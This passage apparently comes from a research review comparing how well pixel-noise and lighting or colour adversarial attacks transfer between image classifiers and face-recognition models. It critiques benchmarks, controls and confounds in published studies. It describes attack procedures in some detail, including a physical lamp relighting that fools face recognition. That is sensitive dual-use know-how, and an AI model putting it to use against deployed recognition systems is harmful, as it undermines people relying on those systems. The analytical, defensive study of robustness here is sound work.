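| Inception-v3 | 17.7 | 37.4 | 57.3 | 57.1 | 38.9 | 52.1 | 85.5 | 91.4 | 98.7 |
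| ViT | 7.5 | 14.5 | 31.9 | 27.5 | 15.3 | 24.5 | 50.1 | 68.4 | 90.6 |
| PiT | 11.7 | 22.5 | 47.0 | 39.7 | 16.5 | 36.9 | 68.7 | 80.8 | 95.3 |
| Visformer | 14.4 | 26.2 | 54.5 | 49.5 | 23.2 | 48.1 | 76.9 | 88.7 | 97.1 |
| Swin | 15.7 | 28.1 | 53.5 | 45.3 | 19.0 | 43.5 | 73.6 | 88.3 | 96.3 |

The average success rate on the seven unseen models rises from 19.6% for I-FGSM to 34.3% for MI-FGSM, 86.7% for MEF and 96.5% for OPS. Wang and colleagues report different averages because they include the source model and the defended models. All nine attacks fool the source model, ResNet-50, almost every time, so the improvement is entirely in transfer.

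Ensembles helped too, though less than OPS. With the four convolutional networks as joint sources, the basic ensemble fooled ViT on 32.2% of images and Swin on 65.3%, more than double the rates for MI-FGSM on ResNet-50 alone. The best ensemble method, which samples variants of the source networks, reached 53.7% on ViT and 82.1% on Swin. With only one source network, OPS did better than this on every transformer, though it needed extra gradient computations.

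Wang and colleagues warn against ranking attacks across families, because an attacker can combine them. OPS itself combines momentum, sampled neighbours and altered copies. Its lead is good evidence of what pixel noise can achieve, but weaker evidence for the value of any one technique.

### Defended models and a 40% floor

The benchmark also includes five defences. One is an adversarially trained model, meaning that its training data included adversarial examples. HGD and NRP are networks meant to remove adversarial perturbations from an image before it reaches the classifier. Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of the image with random noise added and combines the predictions. DiffPure adds noise to the image, then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

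| Attack | Adversarial training | HGD | Randomized smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7 | 5.9 | 26.2 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6 | 17.9 | 27.4 | 58.5 | 13.3 |
| Variance tuning | 41.9 | 47.5 | 30.5 | 61.3 | 22.9 |
| DIM | 41.4 | 42.0 | 28.8 | 58.3 | 19.9 |
| TIM | 41.7 | 25.4 | 32.5 | 56.6 | 32.3 |
| SIM | 40.8 | 35.6 | 28.3 | 60.3 | 17.7 |
| PGN | 49.0 | 75.2 | 42.3 | 78.0 | 44.5 |
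| MEF | 47.6 | 86.7 | 41.2 | 81.6 | 44.3 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 98.1 | 69.4 | 92.5 | 88.9 |

The success rates in the adversarial training column are probably just the model's ordinary error rate on unaltered images, because they barely change with the attack. I-FGSM succeeds on 39.7% of images there, compared with only 5.9% against HGD and 7.5% on the undefended ViT. ADA, another attack in the benchmark, fooled VGG-16 on 89.4% of images, far more than I-FGSM did, but succeeded on only 38.4% against the adversarially trained model. Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer as a success, and they don't report the model's error rate on unaltered images, which would show whether this explanation is right.

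Other results support this. Ordinary mistakes rarely produce the label that a targeted attack needs, and almost all the targeted attacks scored 0.3% or less on this model. *Random Transformation of Image Brightness for Adversarial Attack* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) started only from images that all its networks classified correctly. Three other adversarially trained networks then misclassified between 4.1% and 9.3% of its I-FGSM examples, far below 40%.

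If the 39.7% floor is ordinary error, the attacks are much weaker on this model than they appear in the table. MEF fooled the model on about 13% of the images it would otherwise have classified correctly, and OPS on about 35%. The training method comes from *Fast is better than free* (2020), which trained ImageNet classifiers to resist changes of 2/255 or 4/255. An attack at 16/255 far exceeds both limits, yet most pixel attacks added few errors. Randomized smoothing also has a floor, at about 26%, and the same correction puts OPS's success rate at about 59%.

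TIM blurs the gradient, which makes neighbouring pixels tend to change together, so its perturbations should be smoother than MI-FGSM's. On the seven undefended models, TIM's average success rate was lower than MI-FGSM's, at 31.1% against 34.3%. Against DiffPure, it was more than twice as high, at 32.3% against 13.3%. Smoothness therefore seems to help a perturbation survive cleaning rather than exploit a weakness that models share.

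### Weak baselines

The benchmark also shows that claims of progress have been unreliable. Variance tuning, from 2021, fooled ViT on 31.9% of images. AI-FGTM, from 2022, reached only 13.2%, below even MI-FGSM, and AdaMSI-FGM, from 2024, reached 15.1%. Among attacks that alter the image, DEM, a 2020 method that averages over several resized copies, reached 48.2%, while a 2025 method that masks blocks of the image reached 17.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that many papers left out strong earlier attacks, or compared an attack that alters the image only with attacks that don't. They add that several studies test images with fractional pixel values, which would be rounded off if the images were saved to files.

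A change of light that transfers better than I-FGSM or MI-FGSM has outperformed only the weakest pixel attacks. OPS transfers far better than either, so the choice of pixel attack matters in any comparison with light.

The latent attack by Shaar and colleagues illustrates the problem. It beat every pixel attack they tried against transformers, but they tried neither MEF nor OPS. Setting their results beside the benchmark's, with ResNet-50 as the source in both, gives these averages:

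| Unseen models | Latent attack | MEF | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, MobileNet-v2, Inception-v3 | 89.0% | 93.6% | 98.7% |
| ViT, PiT, Visformer, Swin | 86.5% | 81.6% | 94.8% |

The two teams used different sets of 1,000 images, so small differences between their results mean little. Still, both ran the pixel attacks P2FA and BFA, and their results agree to within 4.3 percentage points on every unseen model both tested. The latent attack does modestly better than MEF on transformers, but OPS beats it on every model. This shows that an attacker can use a convolutional network to craft examples that fool transformers while perturbing pixels directly. Classifiers may still share weaknesses to smooth changes, because OPS perturbations have to survive random resizing and may be fairly smooth themselves.

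### Light as a training aid

Some of the attacks in the benchmark already use changes of brightness, though only while computing the noise. SIM replaces the ordinary gradient with an average over m copies of the image at different scales:

(1/m) · [∇ₓL(f(s₁x), y) + … + ∇ₓL(f(sₘx), y)]

If black has a pixel value of zero, scaling the image by ¼ darkens it and weakens the perturbation too, so a change of 16 steps becomes one of 4. SIM therefore favours perturbations that still work at a fraction of their strength on a darker copy of the photograph.

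Adding SIM to MI-FGSM raised the success rate from 57.9% to 70.2% on VGG-16 and from 14.5% to 24.5% on ViT. The average over the seven unseen models rose from 34.3% to 48.5%, close to the 50.9% that DIM gets from resizing and padding. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Samples by Path-Augmented Method* (2023) extends the idea to colour. Its attack, PAM, blends the image towards plain colours chosen from the 27 combinations of three levels each of red, green and blue. PAM averaged 58.9% on the same seven models, though some of the gain may come from a small network it also trains to decide how far to blend.

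Yang and colleagues used random brightness instead of fixed scales. At each step, with probability 0.5, their attack multiplies the image's brightness by a random factor between 1/16 and 1. It then takes an MI-FGSM step using the gradient from the resulting image. Because MI-FGSM normalises each gradient, a very dark copy counts as much as a bright one. They made adversarial examples on each of four ordinary networks, at a limit of 16 steps, and tested each set on the other three and on the three adversarially trained networks. The table gives averages calculated from their results, excluding the source models.

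| Attack | Ordinary networks | Adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 52.4% | 16.3% |
| DIM | 69.5% | 24.2% |
| Random brightness | 70.0% | 32.1% |
| Random brightness and DIM | 73.0% | 38.9% |

On ordinary networks, random brightness did about as well as DIM, but somewhat worse when the source was a ResNet (62.7% against 66.2%). The clear gain was on adversarially trained networks. With Inception-v4 as the source, adding random brightness raised DIM's average on them from 21.6% to 45.5%.

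Yang and colleagues also designed perturbations against six of the seven networks at once and tested them on the seventh. Random brightness with DIM had a 72.1% success rate on adversarially trained networks, compared with 48.6% for DIM alone. Both figures overstate how well the attacks transfer, because the six source networks always included the other two adversarially trained ones.

OPS, the strongest attack in the benchmark, also changes brightness, because its operators include SIM's scaling. ODI, a targeted attack, does too. Before computing each gradient, it pastes the adversarial image onto a three-dimensional object and renders it under random lighting and from a random viewpoint.

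SIM and random brightness suggest that varying the light while computing a perturbation makes it less dependent on its source model, at least when the perturbation can still vary at every pixel. They do not show that a change of light can itself fool an unseen model, because the finished image in all these attacks has its original lighting plus pixel noise within the limit. The method also probably depends on the source model still recognising many of the darkened copies, since a gradient from an unrecognisable image would carry little information about the object. A lighting attack instead needs a change of light that makes the model misclassify the object.

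### Where the case is weaker

The benchmark's untargeted results all use one large budget, 16/255. Noise that changes every pixel value by the full amount has a Euclidean length of about 24 on a 224 by 224 pixel image, nearly five times the limit of 5 that Li and colleagues use. People can often see this noise as grain on smooth areas such as sky or skin. A smaller budget would reduce transfer, but the benchmark doesn't measure by how much.

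Targeted transfer is also much weaker, even though Wang and colleagues ran the targeted attacks for 300 steps instead of ten. L2T, which picks a new combination of alterations at each step, had the best average of the attacks built on ResNet-50. It produced the chosen label for 80.5% of images on VGG-16, 41.5% on ViT and almost none on the adversarially trained model. OPS reached only 19.7% on VGG-16 and 13.0% on ViT. The benchmark lists OPS at 45.2% on the adversarially trained model, where no other targeted attack exceeded 0.3%. The 45.2% figure is hard to believe and may count any wrong label instead of the chosen one.

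A more basic objection is that most transfer evaluations give attackers two advantages they would not have against a company's private classifier. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) surveyed published transfer attacks in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* and found that nearly all the evaluations used source and unseen models with overlapping training data and the same labels. The undefended models in the benchmark are all ImageNet classifiers, so the objection applies to them too.

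To test how much this matters, Jalwana and colleagues collected about two million images from the web and trained source models on parts of that collection. In one test, each source model only had to distinguish one class, such as trailer trucks, from everything else. They then trained a network to generate perturbations against these models and tested the perturbations on standard ImageNet classifiers. Accuracy fell by between 10.66% and 20.51% on average, depending on the generator's design and input, which is a small effect compared with the success rates in the benchmark. But the two-class source models and the choice of generator also affect this result, so we can't tell from it how well OPS would work against a model trained on different photographs.

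## The case for light in rendered scenes and relit faces

Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) argue in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* that an attacker can change an image far more by relighting a rendered scene than a pixel limit would allow, because the result still looks like the same object under different light. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who attacked Clarifai.) In their illustrations, a "small" change of light moved the most affected pixel by 0.12 on a scale of 0 to 1 (about 31 steps out of 255), and a "large" one moved it by 0.82 (about 209 steps). Even the small change is nearly twice the pixel benchmark's limit of 16 steps.

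Extra room for changes helps transfer only if unseen models fail under the same light as the source model. Liu and colleagues tested this on rendered objects, and a second team on photographs of faces.

### From light to pixels

Liu and colleagues use a simple model of light. Every surface is diffuse, meaning that it scatters light equally in all directions, roughly as plaster does. The light comes from far away and bounces once before it reaches the camera. The brightness of a point on the object is then

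R = ρ ∫ u(ω) max(ω · n, 0) dω

Here u(ω) is the light arriving from direction ω, and the integral sums over all directions. The normal n is the direction the surface faces, and the albedo ρ is the share of light that the surface reflects. The product ω · n is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A lamp straight in front of the surface contributes all of its light, one at 60° contributes half, and one behind the surface contributes none. The model leaves out highlights, cast shadows and light that one surface reflects onto another.

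An attack on the lighting has to describe u(ω) with a short list of numbers. Any smooth lighting is approximately a weighted sum of spherical harmonics, written Yₗₘ, with coefficients Uₗₘ, much as a sound is a sum of sine waves. These functions come in bands, and band l contains 2l + 1 of them. Band 0 is uniform light from every direction. Each of the three functions in band 1 is brightest on one side and darkest on the opposite side, and higher bands add finer detail. Liu and colleagues use bands 0 to 6, which contain 49 functions, with separate coefficients for red, green and blue, so their attack has 49 × 3 = 147 numbers to adjust.

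Putting the sum into the integral gives

R = ρ · Σ aₗ Uₗₘ Yₗₘ(n)

where aₗ is a fixed number for each band. Their appendix gives the formula, which works out as follows.

| Band | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients per colour | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| aₗ | 3.14 | 2.09 | 0.79 | 0 | −0.13 | 0 | 0.05 |

A diffuse surface blurs the light because each point collects it from a whole hemisphere. The 18 coefficients in bands 3 and 5 therefore have no effect on the image, and the 22 in bands 4 and 6 have very little. In practice, only about nine of the 49 coefficients per colour are useful to the attack.

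The attacker now needs to know how each coefficient affects the classifier's loss L. By the chain rule, with Iⱼ as the value of pixel j,

∂L/∂Uₗₘ = Σⱼ (∂L/∂Iⱼ) · ρⱼ aₗ Yₗₘ(nⱼ)

This is the projected gradient Jᵀg from the discussion of why errors recur. The classifier supplies the pixel gradient, ∂L/∂Iⱼ, and the renderer supplies the pixel's derivative with respect to a lighting coefficient, ρⱼ aₗ Yₗₘ(nⱼ), which is an entry of J. Each step of the attack changes the coefficients in the direction that raises the loss, renders a new image and recomputes the gradient. A renderer that supplies these derivatives along with the image is called differentiable. Liu and colleagues worked out the derivatives by hand, which made their renderer fast enough for the attack to find an adversarial example in under ten seconds.

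The formula also shows that smooth light doesn't always change the image smoothly. The change at a pixel depends smoothly on n, but n can vary sharply between neighboring pixels on a carved or crumpled surface. The change is also multiplied by ρ, so on a patterned jacket it follows the pattern. A change of light is therefore a low-frequency perturbation on a plain ball, but on a detailed object it contains a lot of high-frequency structure, which the attacker can't choose freely.

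### What the attacker loses on the source model

In *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) compared light with pixel noise against a model that the attacker can see, under the same limit on how much the image could change. They used a neural network that imitates a renderer to trace gradients back to the surface normals, light and material. After each update, they cut back any pixel that had moved more than 18 intensity levels from its original value.

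Their test set was 233 images of three-dimensional models that both AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and ResNet-34 classified correctly. The table gives success rates, followed in brackets by the root-mean-square colour change over the image, in thousandths of the pixel range.

| What the attack changed | AlexNet | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100.0% (5.7) | 99.6% (5.1) |
| Surface normals | 89.3% (10.8) | 88.4% (9.3) |
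| Light | 29.6% (25.8) | 14.2% (29.3) |
| Material | 18.9% (25.8) | 3.4% (55.2) |
| All three physical properties | 94.4% (18.1) | 94.9% (16.4) |

Changing the light altered the images about five times as much as pixel noise did, but still failed on most of them. Changing surface normals, which are also a physical property but can be altered separately at every point, worked nearly as well as changing pixels. Lighting attacks are therefore probably weaker because the attacker has less local control, as expected from the dimension-counting arguments, rather than because the image must be physically possible.

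Zeng and colleagues also tested a model that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. Pixel noise again fooled it more often, making it answer wrongly in 96.3% of cases, compared with 48.7% for changes of light. In a third test, they used Blender, a standard rendering program, and altered 14 parameters covering the light and the object's colour, position and rotation. Out of 102 images, this attack fooled AlexNet on 14 and ResNet-34 on 6, while pixel noise fooled AlexNet on 99 and ResNet-34 on all 102.

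They also ran the process backwards, starting from a successful pixel perturbation and searching for physical properties that would render to the same image. AlexNet still gave the wrong label in only eight cases, and it usually classified the re-rendered image correctly. This may be partly because the search failed, but it also suggests that pixel noise and physical changes produce quite different images, in which case we can infer little about how well one transfers from results on the other.

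Zeng and colleagues tested their examples only on the models used to make them. At equal pixel limits, changes of light were a weaker attack on those models than pixel noise, but an attack's strength on its source model is a poor guide to how well it transfers.

### Rendered objects on four unseen networks

To test transfer, Liu and colleagues rendered 75 detailed three-dimensional models from different angles and against different backgrounds, and kept the renders that ResNet-101 classified correctly. They then took 5,000 adversarial examples made on ResNet and tested them on four other networks. Besides lighting, they tested adversarial geometry, which shifts the corners of the small triangles that make up an object's surface.

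| Unseen network | Adversarial lighting | Adversarial geometry |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 81.2% | 70.3% |
| SqueezeNet | 78.6% | 71.1% |
| VGG | 65.0% | 58.9% |
| DenseNet | 43.5% | 40.1% |

Taken at face value, these rates are high. Lighting changes also fooled all four unseen networks more often than geometry changes did, by 3 to 11 percentage points, even though geometry is the stronger attack when the attacker can see the model. In a separate test of that case, with small limits on both kinds of change, geometry succeeded 95.3% of the time and lighting 61.0%. This pattern would be expected if an attack with many local controls, like geometry, adapts to the source model's fine detail and an attack with a few global controls, like lighting, can't. But nothing indicates that the lighting and geometry examples in the transfer test changed the images by similar amounts, and a larger change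 would transfer better anyway.

The main weakness is that Liu and colleagues report no transfer rates for pixel noise or random light as controls. Their small-limit test did include random light, which succeeded on 9.1% of images compared with 61.0% for adversarial light, but that test measured direct attacks rather than transfer.

They also don't report how often the four unseen networks misclassified the unaltered renders. This could matter a great deal, because the renders were selected only to ensure that ResNet-101 classified them correctly. Computer renders differ from the photographs these networks learned from, and an older network may classify them poorly. If AlexNet got half the unaltered renders wrong, its 81.2% would correspond to a success rate of about 62% on the images it had classified correctly.

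The order of the results makes this worry more serious. AlexNet and SqueezeNet, the least accurate of the four on ordinary photographs, have the highest rates in both columns, and DenseNet, the most accurate, has the lowest. If shared design were driving the transfer, DenseNet should have been among the easiest to fool, because it is the closest to ResNet in design, with both relying on connections that skip layers. The rates seem more likely to reflect how fragile each classifier is in general.

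The rates are also hard to compare with those for pixel attacks because the 5,000 examples had apparently all fooled ResNet already, whereas the pixel benchmark counts every attempt. If the examples came from an attack that succeeds 61% of the time, and the failed attempts fooled no classifier, the 65.0% rate for VGG would fall to about 40% of all attempts. The limit on the light in these 5,000 examples isn't reported, so this only indicates how much the counting rule could matter.

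### Transfer to new viewpoints

In the same work, Liu and colleagues also measured transfer between camera views, which is easy to mistake for transfer between models. They took 500 views of an object that the classifier recognised, computed one adversarial lighting from only some of them, and tested it on all 500. Lighting computed from a single view fooled the classifier on 29.4% of the views, and lighting computed from five views fooled it on 64.2%. Adversarial geometry fooled it on fewer views.

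The classifier here is the one the attacker used, and only the camera moves. Light does well at this because a diffuse surface looks equally bright from every side, so the equation for R has no term for the camera's position. A patch of the object that is too dark from one angle is too dark from every other angle where it is visible. This helps an attacker fool the same classifier as the camera moves, but a second classifier may respond quite differently to the same dark patch.

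Liu and colleagues also used adversarial light for training. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, including oranges, and tested them on 500 photographs of real oranges lit with a projector. Average accuracy was 4.6%. Adding 100 rendered oranges under random light to the training set raised it to 40.4%, and using adversarial light instead raised it to 65.8%. Lighting that was hard for the network in simulation therefore had something in common with lighting that was hard in photographs. But much of the gain came simply from adding rendered oranges under varied light.

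### Relit faces

The face study has the control that Liu and colleagues' transfer test lacks. In *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021) attacked FaceNet and tested the resulting images on two unseen models, ArcFace and CosFace. These models compare photographs rather than choose a label from a list. They turn each photograph into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and treat two photographs as the same person if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is above a threshold.

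No three-dimensional scan of the face is needed. The method estimates the surface normals and the current lighting from the photograph, using the same diffuse model with nine coefficients, bands 0 to 2. If s(n, U) is the shading that light U produces on a surface facing n, the relit image under new light U′ is

I′ = I · s(n, U′) / s(n, U)

The albedo cancels, so the attacker doesn't have to work out the colour of the skin. If a point on the cheek had a shading of 0.5 and the new light gives it 0.4, its pixel value falls by a fifth. The attack then takes ten steps to adjust U′ so that FaceNet's embedding of the relit face is as different as possible from the original's, without moving any coefficient by more than ε.

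To measure the damage, Zhang and colleagues took 16 photographs of each person, relit eight, and compared the relit photographs with the unaltered ones across everyone in the set. At any similarity threshold, a model correctly matches some share of the same-person pairs and wrongly matches some share of the different-person pairs. The ROC curve plots the first share against the second for every threshold. The area under the curve, AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher similarity than a randomly chosen different-person pair. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

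The table gives results on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The last row is the fall under random light divided by the fall under adversarial light, both at ε = 0.8.

| Light | FaceNet (source) | ArcFace | CosFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9965 | 0.9459 | 0.9613 |
| Random, ε = 0.8 | 0.9506 | 0.8769 | 0.8842 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.4 | 0.8952 | 0.8394 | 0.8486 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.8 | 0.7245 | 0.7300 | 0.7328 |
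| Share of the fall due to random light | 17% | 32% | 34% |

At ε = 0.8, adversarial light lowered ArcFace's AUC by 0.216, and random light lowered it by 0.069. Random light alone would have caused about a third of the drop on each unseen model, compared with about a sixth on FaceNet. On a second dataset, VGGFace2, it would have caused 37% of the drop on each unseen model and 21% on FaceNet.

On CelebA, light computed on FaceNet lowered FaceNet's own score by 0.226 more than random light did. The difference was 0.147 for ArcFace and 0.151 for CosFace, so roughly two-thirds of the effect carried over. This is the best evidence in either study that a change of light computed on one model can lower another's score. The table also gives each unseen model's score on the original photographs, so its ordinary errors can't be mistaken for transfer.

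### Was the random light strong enough?

The control is probably too mild, however. Random light draws each coefficient's change evenly from the range −ε to ε, so at ε = 0.8 the root-mean-square change is about 0.46. The attack moves every coefficient by ε/10 at each step, and a coefficient whose gradient keeps the same sign ends up at the full ε. Adversarial changes therefore tend to be larger than random ones, even though both have the same limit. BRISQUE, an automatic image-quality score where higher is worse, also suggests that the random changes were milder. The score was 33.5 for the original CelebA photographs, 38.1 under random light at ε = 0.8 and 44.7 under adversarial light.

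A stricter comparison sets random light at ε = 0.8 against adversarial light at ε = 0.4. The attack can then move each coefficient by at most 0.4, so the random changes are slightly larger by root mean square. Adversarial light still lowered AUC more, by 0.107 against 0.069 for ArcFace and by 0.113 against 0.077 for CosFace. But random light alone produced about two-thirds of the adversarial drop on both unseen models, compared with one third in the less strict comparison.

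Both figures are approximate, because equal changes in the coefficients don't always look equally strong and Zhang and colleagues describe two ways of rendering the random light, one of which uses a separate relighting network. The attacker's choice of light seems to matter on unseen models, but it may account for only a third of the damage at moderate strength.

### When the unseen models suffer more

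Some of the results look almost too good, because the attack hurt unseen models more than FaceNet, the model it was designed to fool. At ε = 0.2 on CelebA, adversarial light lowered FaceNet's AUC by 0.012, ArcFace's by 0.029 and CosFace's by 0.030. Zhang and colleagues also trained a network to predict adversarial light in a single pass, penalizing the average change in the image instead of limiting the coefficients. The better version lowered FaceNet's AUC by 0.033 and those of the two unseen models by 0.093 and 0.095, nearly three times as much.

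Light tuned to FaceNet is very unlikely to suit ArcFace better than it suits FaceNet. The unseen models more likely drop further because they start with less margin. FaceNet starts at 0.9965, so its similarities can shift a good deal before many pairs change order. ArcFace and CosFace start lower, and random light also hurts them more. No random control matches the predicted light in size, so we can't tell how much of its effect on these two models is transfer.

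Zhang and colleagues also found that, at the two larger budgets, FaceNet was more sensitive to light from below. Few photographs show faces lit from below, so models trained on ordinary photographs could plausibly share this weakness, which would fit the account of transfer through shared cues. Zhang and colleagues mapped light directions only for the attack on FaceNet, so it is unknown whether ArcFace and CosFace fail under the same ones.

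### Why there is no pixel attack in the face study

Zhang and colleagues left out pixel attacks "for the fairness of the comparison", because such attacks can tune every pixel independently while theirs adjusts only nine numbers. That is reasonable for attacks on the source model, where more freedom nearly always helps and Zeng and colleagues had already shown that changes of light did worse than pixel noise. It is less convincing for transfer, because extra freedom can make an attack overfit to its source. The comparison would have shown whether overfitting cancels the advantage of that freedom on unseen models. Zhang and colleagues already had the models, the photographs and the metric, so running MI-FGSM on FaceNet and scoring the results on ArcFace and CosFace would have taken little extra work.

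### One volunteer and a lamp

The last test in the face study used real light. Zhang and colleagues photographed a volunteer, computed an adversarial lighting from the photograph, and had a robotic arm move a bulb until the light on the face nearly matched it. To guide the arm, they repeatedly estimated the current lighting from the camera image and compared how a plain sphere would look under the estimated and computed lighting.

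The original photograph had a similarity of 0.7099 to a reference picture of the same person. The computed relighting lowered this to 0.3107, and the real lamp lowered it to 0.5896, about 30% of the computed effect. Random relighting made only a slight difference. The lamp's effect was probably weaker partly because a single bulb had to imitate a pattern of light from all directions. The test used one face and one computed lighting, so it shows that the effect can survive outside the computer, but not how often. All of these scores came from FaceNet, which the attacker had used, so the lamp was never tested against an unseen model.

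## The case for light and colour edits to photographs

Lightness and colour edits start from ordinary photographs, so researchers can compare how well they and pixel noise transfer, using the same images and networks. Some published attacks change lightness but not colour, while others mainly change colour. The colour attacks often transfer well, but their success isn't evidence that changes of light do.

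### A lightness curve in 64 pieces

The most direct comparison with noise comes from *ALA* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2022), which describes the Adversarial Lightness Attack. The attack converts a photograph to Lab, a colour space with one channel for lightness (L), one for green to red (a) and one for blue to yellow (b). It changes only L and then recombines the channels.

A curve gives every old lightness value a new one. With lightness on a scale from 0 to 1, ALA divides the scale into T = 64 equal pieces, and piece t has a slope parameter θₜ. A pixel whose lightness x falls in piece t gets the new value

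F(x) = (T / Σθ) · [θₜ(x − (t − 1)/T) + (θ₁ + … + θₜ₋₁)/T]

The last term adds up the pieces below x, and dividing by Σθ makes the curve end at 1. If all the parameters are equal, F(x) = x and the photograph doesn't change. With four pieces and θ = (1, −0.5, 2, 1.5), a lightness of 0.25 stays at 0.25 but 0.5 drops to 0.125, so a patch that started at 0.5 ends up darker than one that started at 0.25.

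Photo-editing curves normally keep every slope positive to prevent such reversals. Huang and colleagues allow negative slopes because real scenes contain complicated mixtures of light and shade, so people accept some odd ones. The attack runs as follows:

1. Draw each of the 64 parameters at random between −0.2 and 0.8.
2. Apply the curve, convert the image back to ordinary colour and give it to the source model. If the model misclassifies the image, save it.
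3. Compute the gradient of the loss for the 64 parameters and take a step of fixed length.
4. Repeat for 100 steps without stopping at the first success, and keep the last image that fooled the source model.

Two constraints keep the edited photograph looking natural. The new lightness values must stay between the darkest and lightest values in the original, which prevents blown-out highlights and solid black shadows. The loss also rewards steep slopes, because a flat section of the curve would merge many different tones into one.

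ALA has few parameters, but its changes need not be smooth across the image. A pixel's new lightness depends on its original lightness and not on its position, and each piece covers only 1/64 of the lightness range. Neighbouring pixels in fur or grass can therefore fall into different pieces, so that one gets lighter while the other gets darker. This can make the change much more fine-grained than the effect of a lamp. If ALA transferred well, that would only indirectly support the idea that networks share a weakness to smooth changes.

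### Twelve pairs of networks

Huang and colleagues attacked 3,000 ImageNet photographs using four convolutional networks: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-19 and MobileNet-v2. Each network served in turn as the source model for tests on the other three, giving 12 pairs. For comparison, they also ran three pixel attacks. PGD, which is I-FGSM from a random starting point, had a limit of 2/255. C&W searches for a change that is small in Euclidean distance. They set the limit for MI-FGSM, a momentum attack, at 4/255 so that its images would be similar in quality to ALA's.

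They also ran four attacks that have no small limit on how much each pixel can change. ColorFool (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) recolours parts of a photograph. ACE adjusts red, green and blue using a separate curve for each, EdgeFool exaggerates fine detail, and FilterFool imitates standard photo filters. The table gives averages calculated from their results.

| Attack | What it changes | Mean success over 12 pairs | Mean LPIPS |
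|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Pixels, up to 2/255 | 5.4% | 0.005 |
| C&W | Pixels, small Euclidean change | 9.4% | 0.005 |
| MI-FGSM | Pixels, up to 4/255 | 32.0% | 0.050 |
| ColorFool | Colour | 26.9% | 0.207 |
| EdgeFool | Fine detail | 27.2% | 0.126 |
| FilterFool | Tone and detail | 32.4% | 0.111 |
| ALA | Lightness | 32.8% | 0.117 |
| ACE | Colour and lightness | 50.9% | 0.294 |

These rates probably leave out photographs that the unseen model had already misclassified, because ordinary networks get far more than 5% of ImageNet photographs wrong.

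ALA transfers six times as often as PGD but less than one percentage point more often than MI-FGSM. It beats MI-FGSM on seven of the 12 pairs, and which one wins depends mostly on the unseen model. ALA averages 40.9% on VGG-19 and 40.3% on MobileNet-v2, compared with 33.6% and 34.6% for MI-FGSM. MI-FGSM does better on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, averaging 30.9% and 28.8%, compared with 27.1% and 22.8% for ALA. VGG-19 and MobileNet-v2 are the less accurate networks on ordinary photographs, so they may misclassify more photographs under any unusual lighting. The study has no control with random lighting changes, which would have tested this.

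ALA also changed the images more, with an LPIPS more than twice that of MI-FGSM. Huang and colleagues used two automatic quality scores, NIQE and PIQE, that are computed without the original photograph. NIQE slightly favoured ALA, and PIQE clearly favoured MI-FGSM. The paper's claim that the two attacks had similar image quality therefore depends on which measure is used.

They repeated the test on 1,095 photographs from Places-365, a scene-classification dataset. Over six pairs of networks, ALA and MI-FGSM both averaged about 41.5%, and ACE averaged 59.7%. The gap in LPIPS was smaller this time (0.096 for MI-FGSM and 0.125 for ALA). Light has no clear advantage over momentum noise on either dataset, even though the noise used only a quarter of the 16/255 limit in the pixel benchmark.

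### Transfer rises with the size of the change

Huang and colleagues also tested eight versions of ALA with different components switched on or off, using ResNet-50 as the source model. The table lists the versions in order of LPIPS.

| Version of ALA | Success on ResNet-50 | Mean success on three unseen models | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both constraints | 74.0% | 11.5% | 0.039 |
| Range constraint only | 73.7% | 12.6% | 0.041 |
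| Reward for steep slopes only | 83.7% | 18.5% | 0.066 |
| Plain curve | 84.3% | 20.0% | 0.072 |
| Negative slopes allowed | 94.2% | 25.1% | 0.080 |
| Random start | 85.6% | 26.3% | 0.097 |
| Full attack, with all four | 97.5% | 38.7% | 0.124 |
| Negative slopes and random start, no constraints | 99.0% | 57.9% | 0.195 |

Transfer rose with every increase in LPIPS. The last version fooled DenseNet-121 on 44.8% of images, VGG-19 on 64.0% and MobileNet-v2 on 65.0%, but its images looked the least natural. From the same source model, MI-FGSM averaged 32.3% at an LPIPS of 0.051, a higher average than any of the first six versions, including one with nearly twice its LPIPS.

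ACE's lead over ALA also looks less impressive in this table. With ResNet-50 as the source, ACE averaged 53.6% at an LPIPS of 0.297. The unconstrained version of ALA did slightly better with a smaller change, and without altering the colour channels. ACE's higher rate in the main comparison may therefore come mostly from making larger changes, and not from classifiers being especially vulnerable to changes in colour.

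The random start draws the parameters between −0.2 and 0.8, which makes about a fifth of the slopes negative. After the division by Σθ, the slopes range from roughly −0.7 to 2.7, where 1 means no change in contrast. So the photograph already has strong, strange lighting before the attack computes a gradient. Sun, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2022), in the first version of *ALA*, explain that such images are hard for models and that attacks on them succeed quickly.

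Some of ALA's success on unseen models must therefore come from lighting changes not fitted to the source model. In another test, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on a training set that included 6,000 ALA images. The model's accuracy on photographs with artificial lightness faults rose from 58.93% to 62.01%, which suggests that ALA exploits some of the same weakness as ordinary bad lighting. They did not try fine-tuning on random lightness curves, which might have helped as much.

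Sun and colleagues also tested a milder version that had no random start and stopped as soon as it fooled the source model. Its LPIPS was between 0.038 and 0.052, close to that of MI-FGSM in the later comparison. On the same ten pairs of networks, the milder version averaged 11.3% and MI-FGSM averaged 31.3%.

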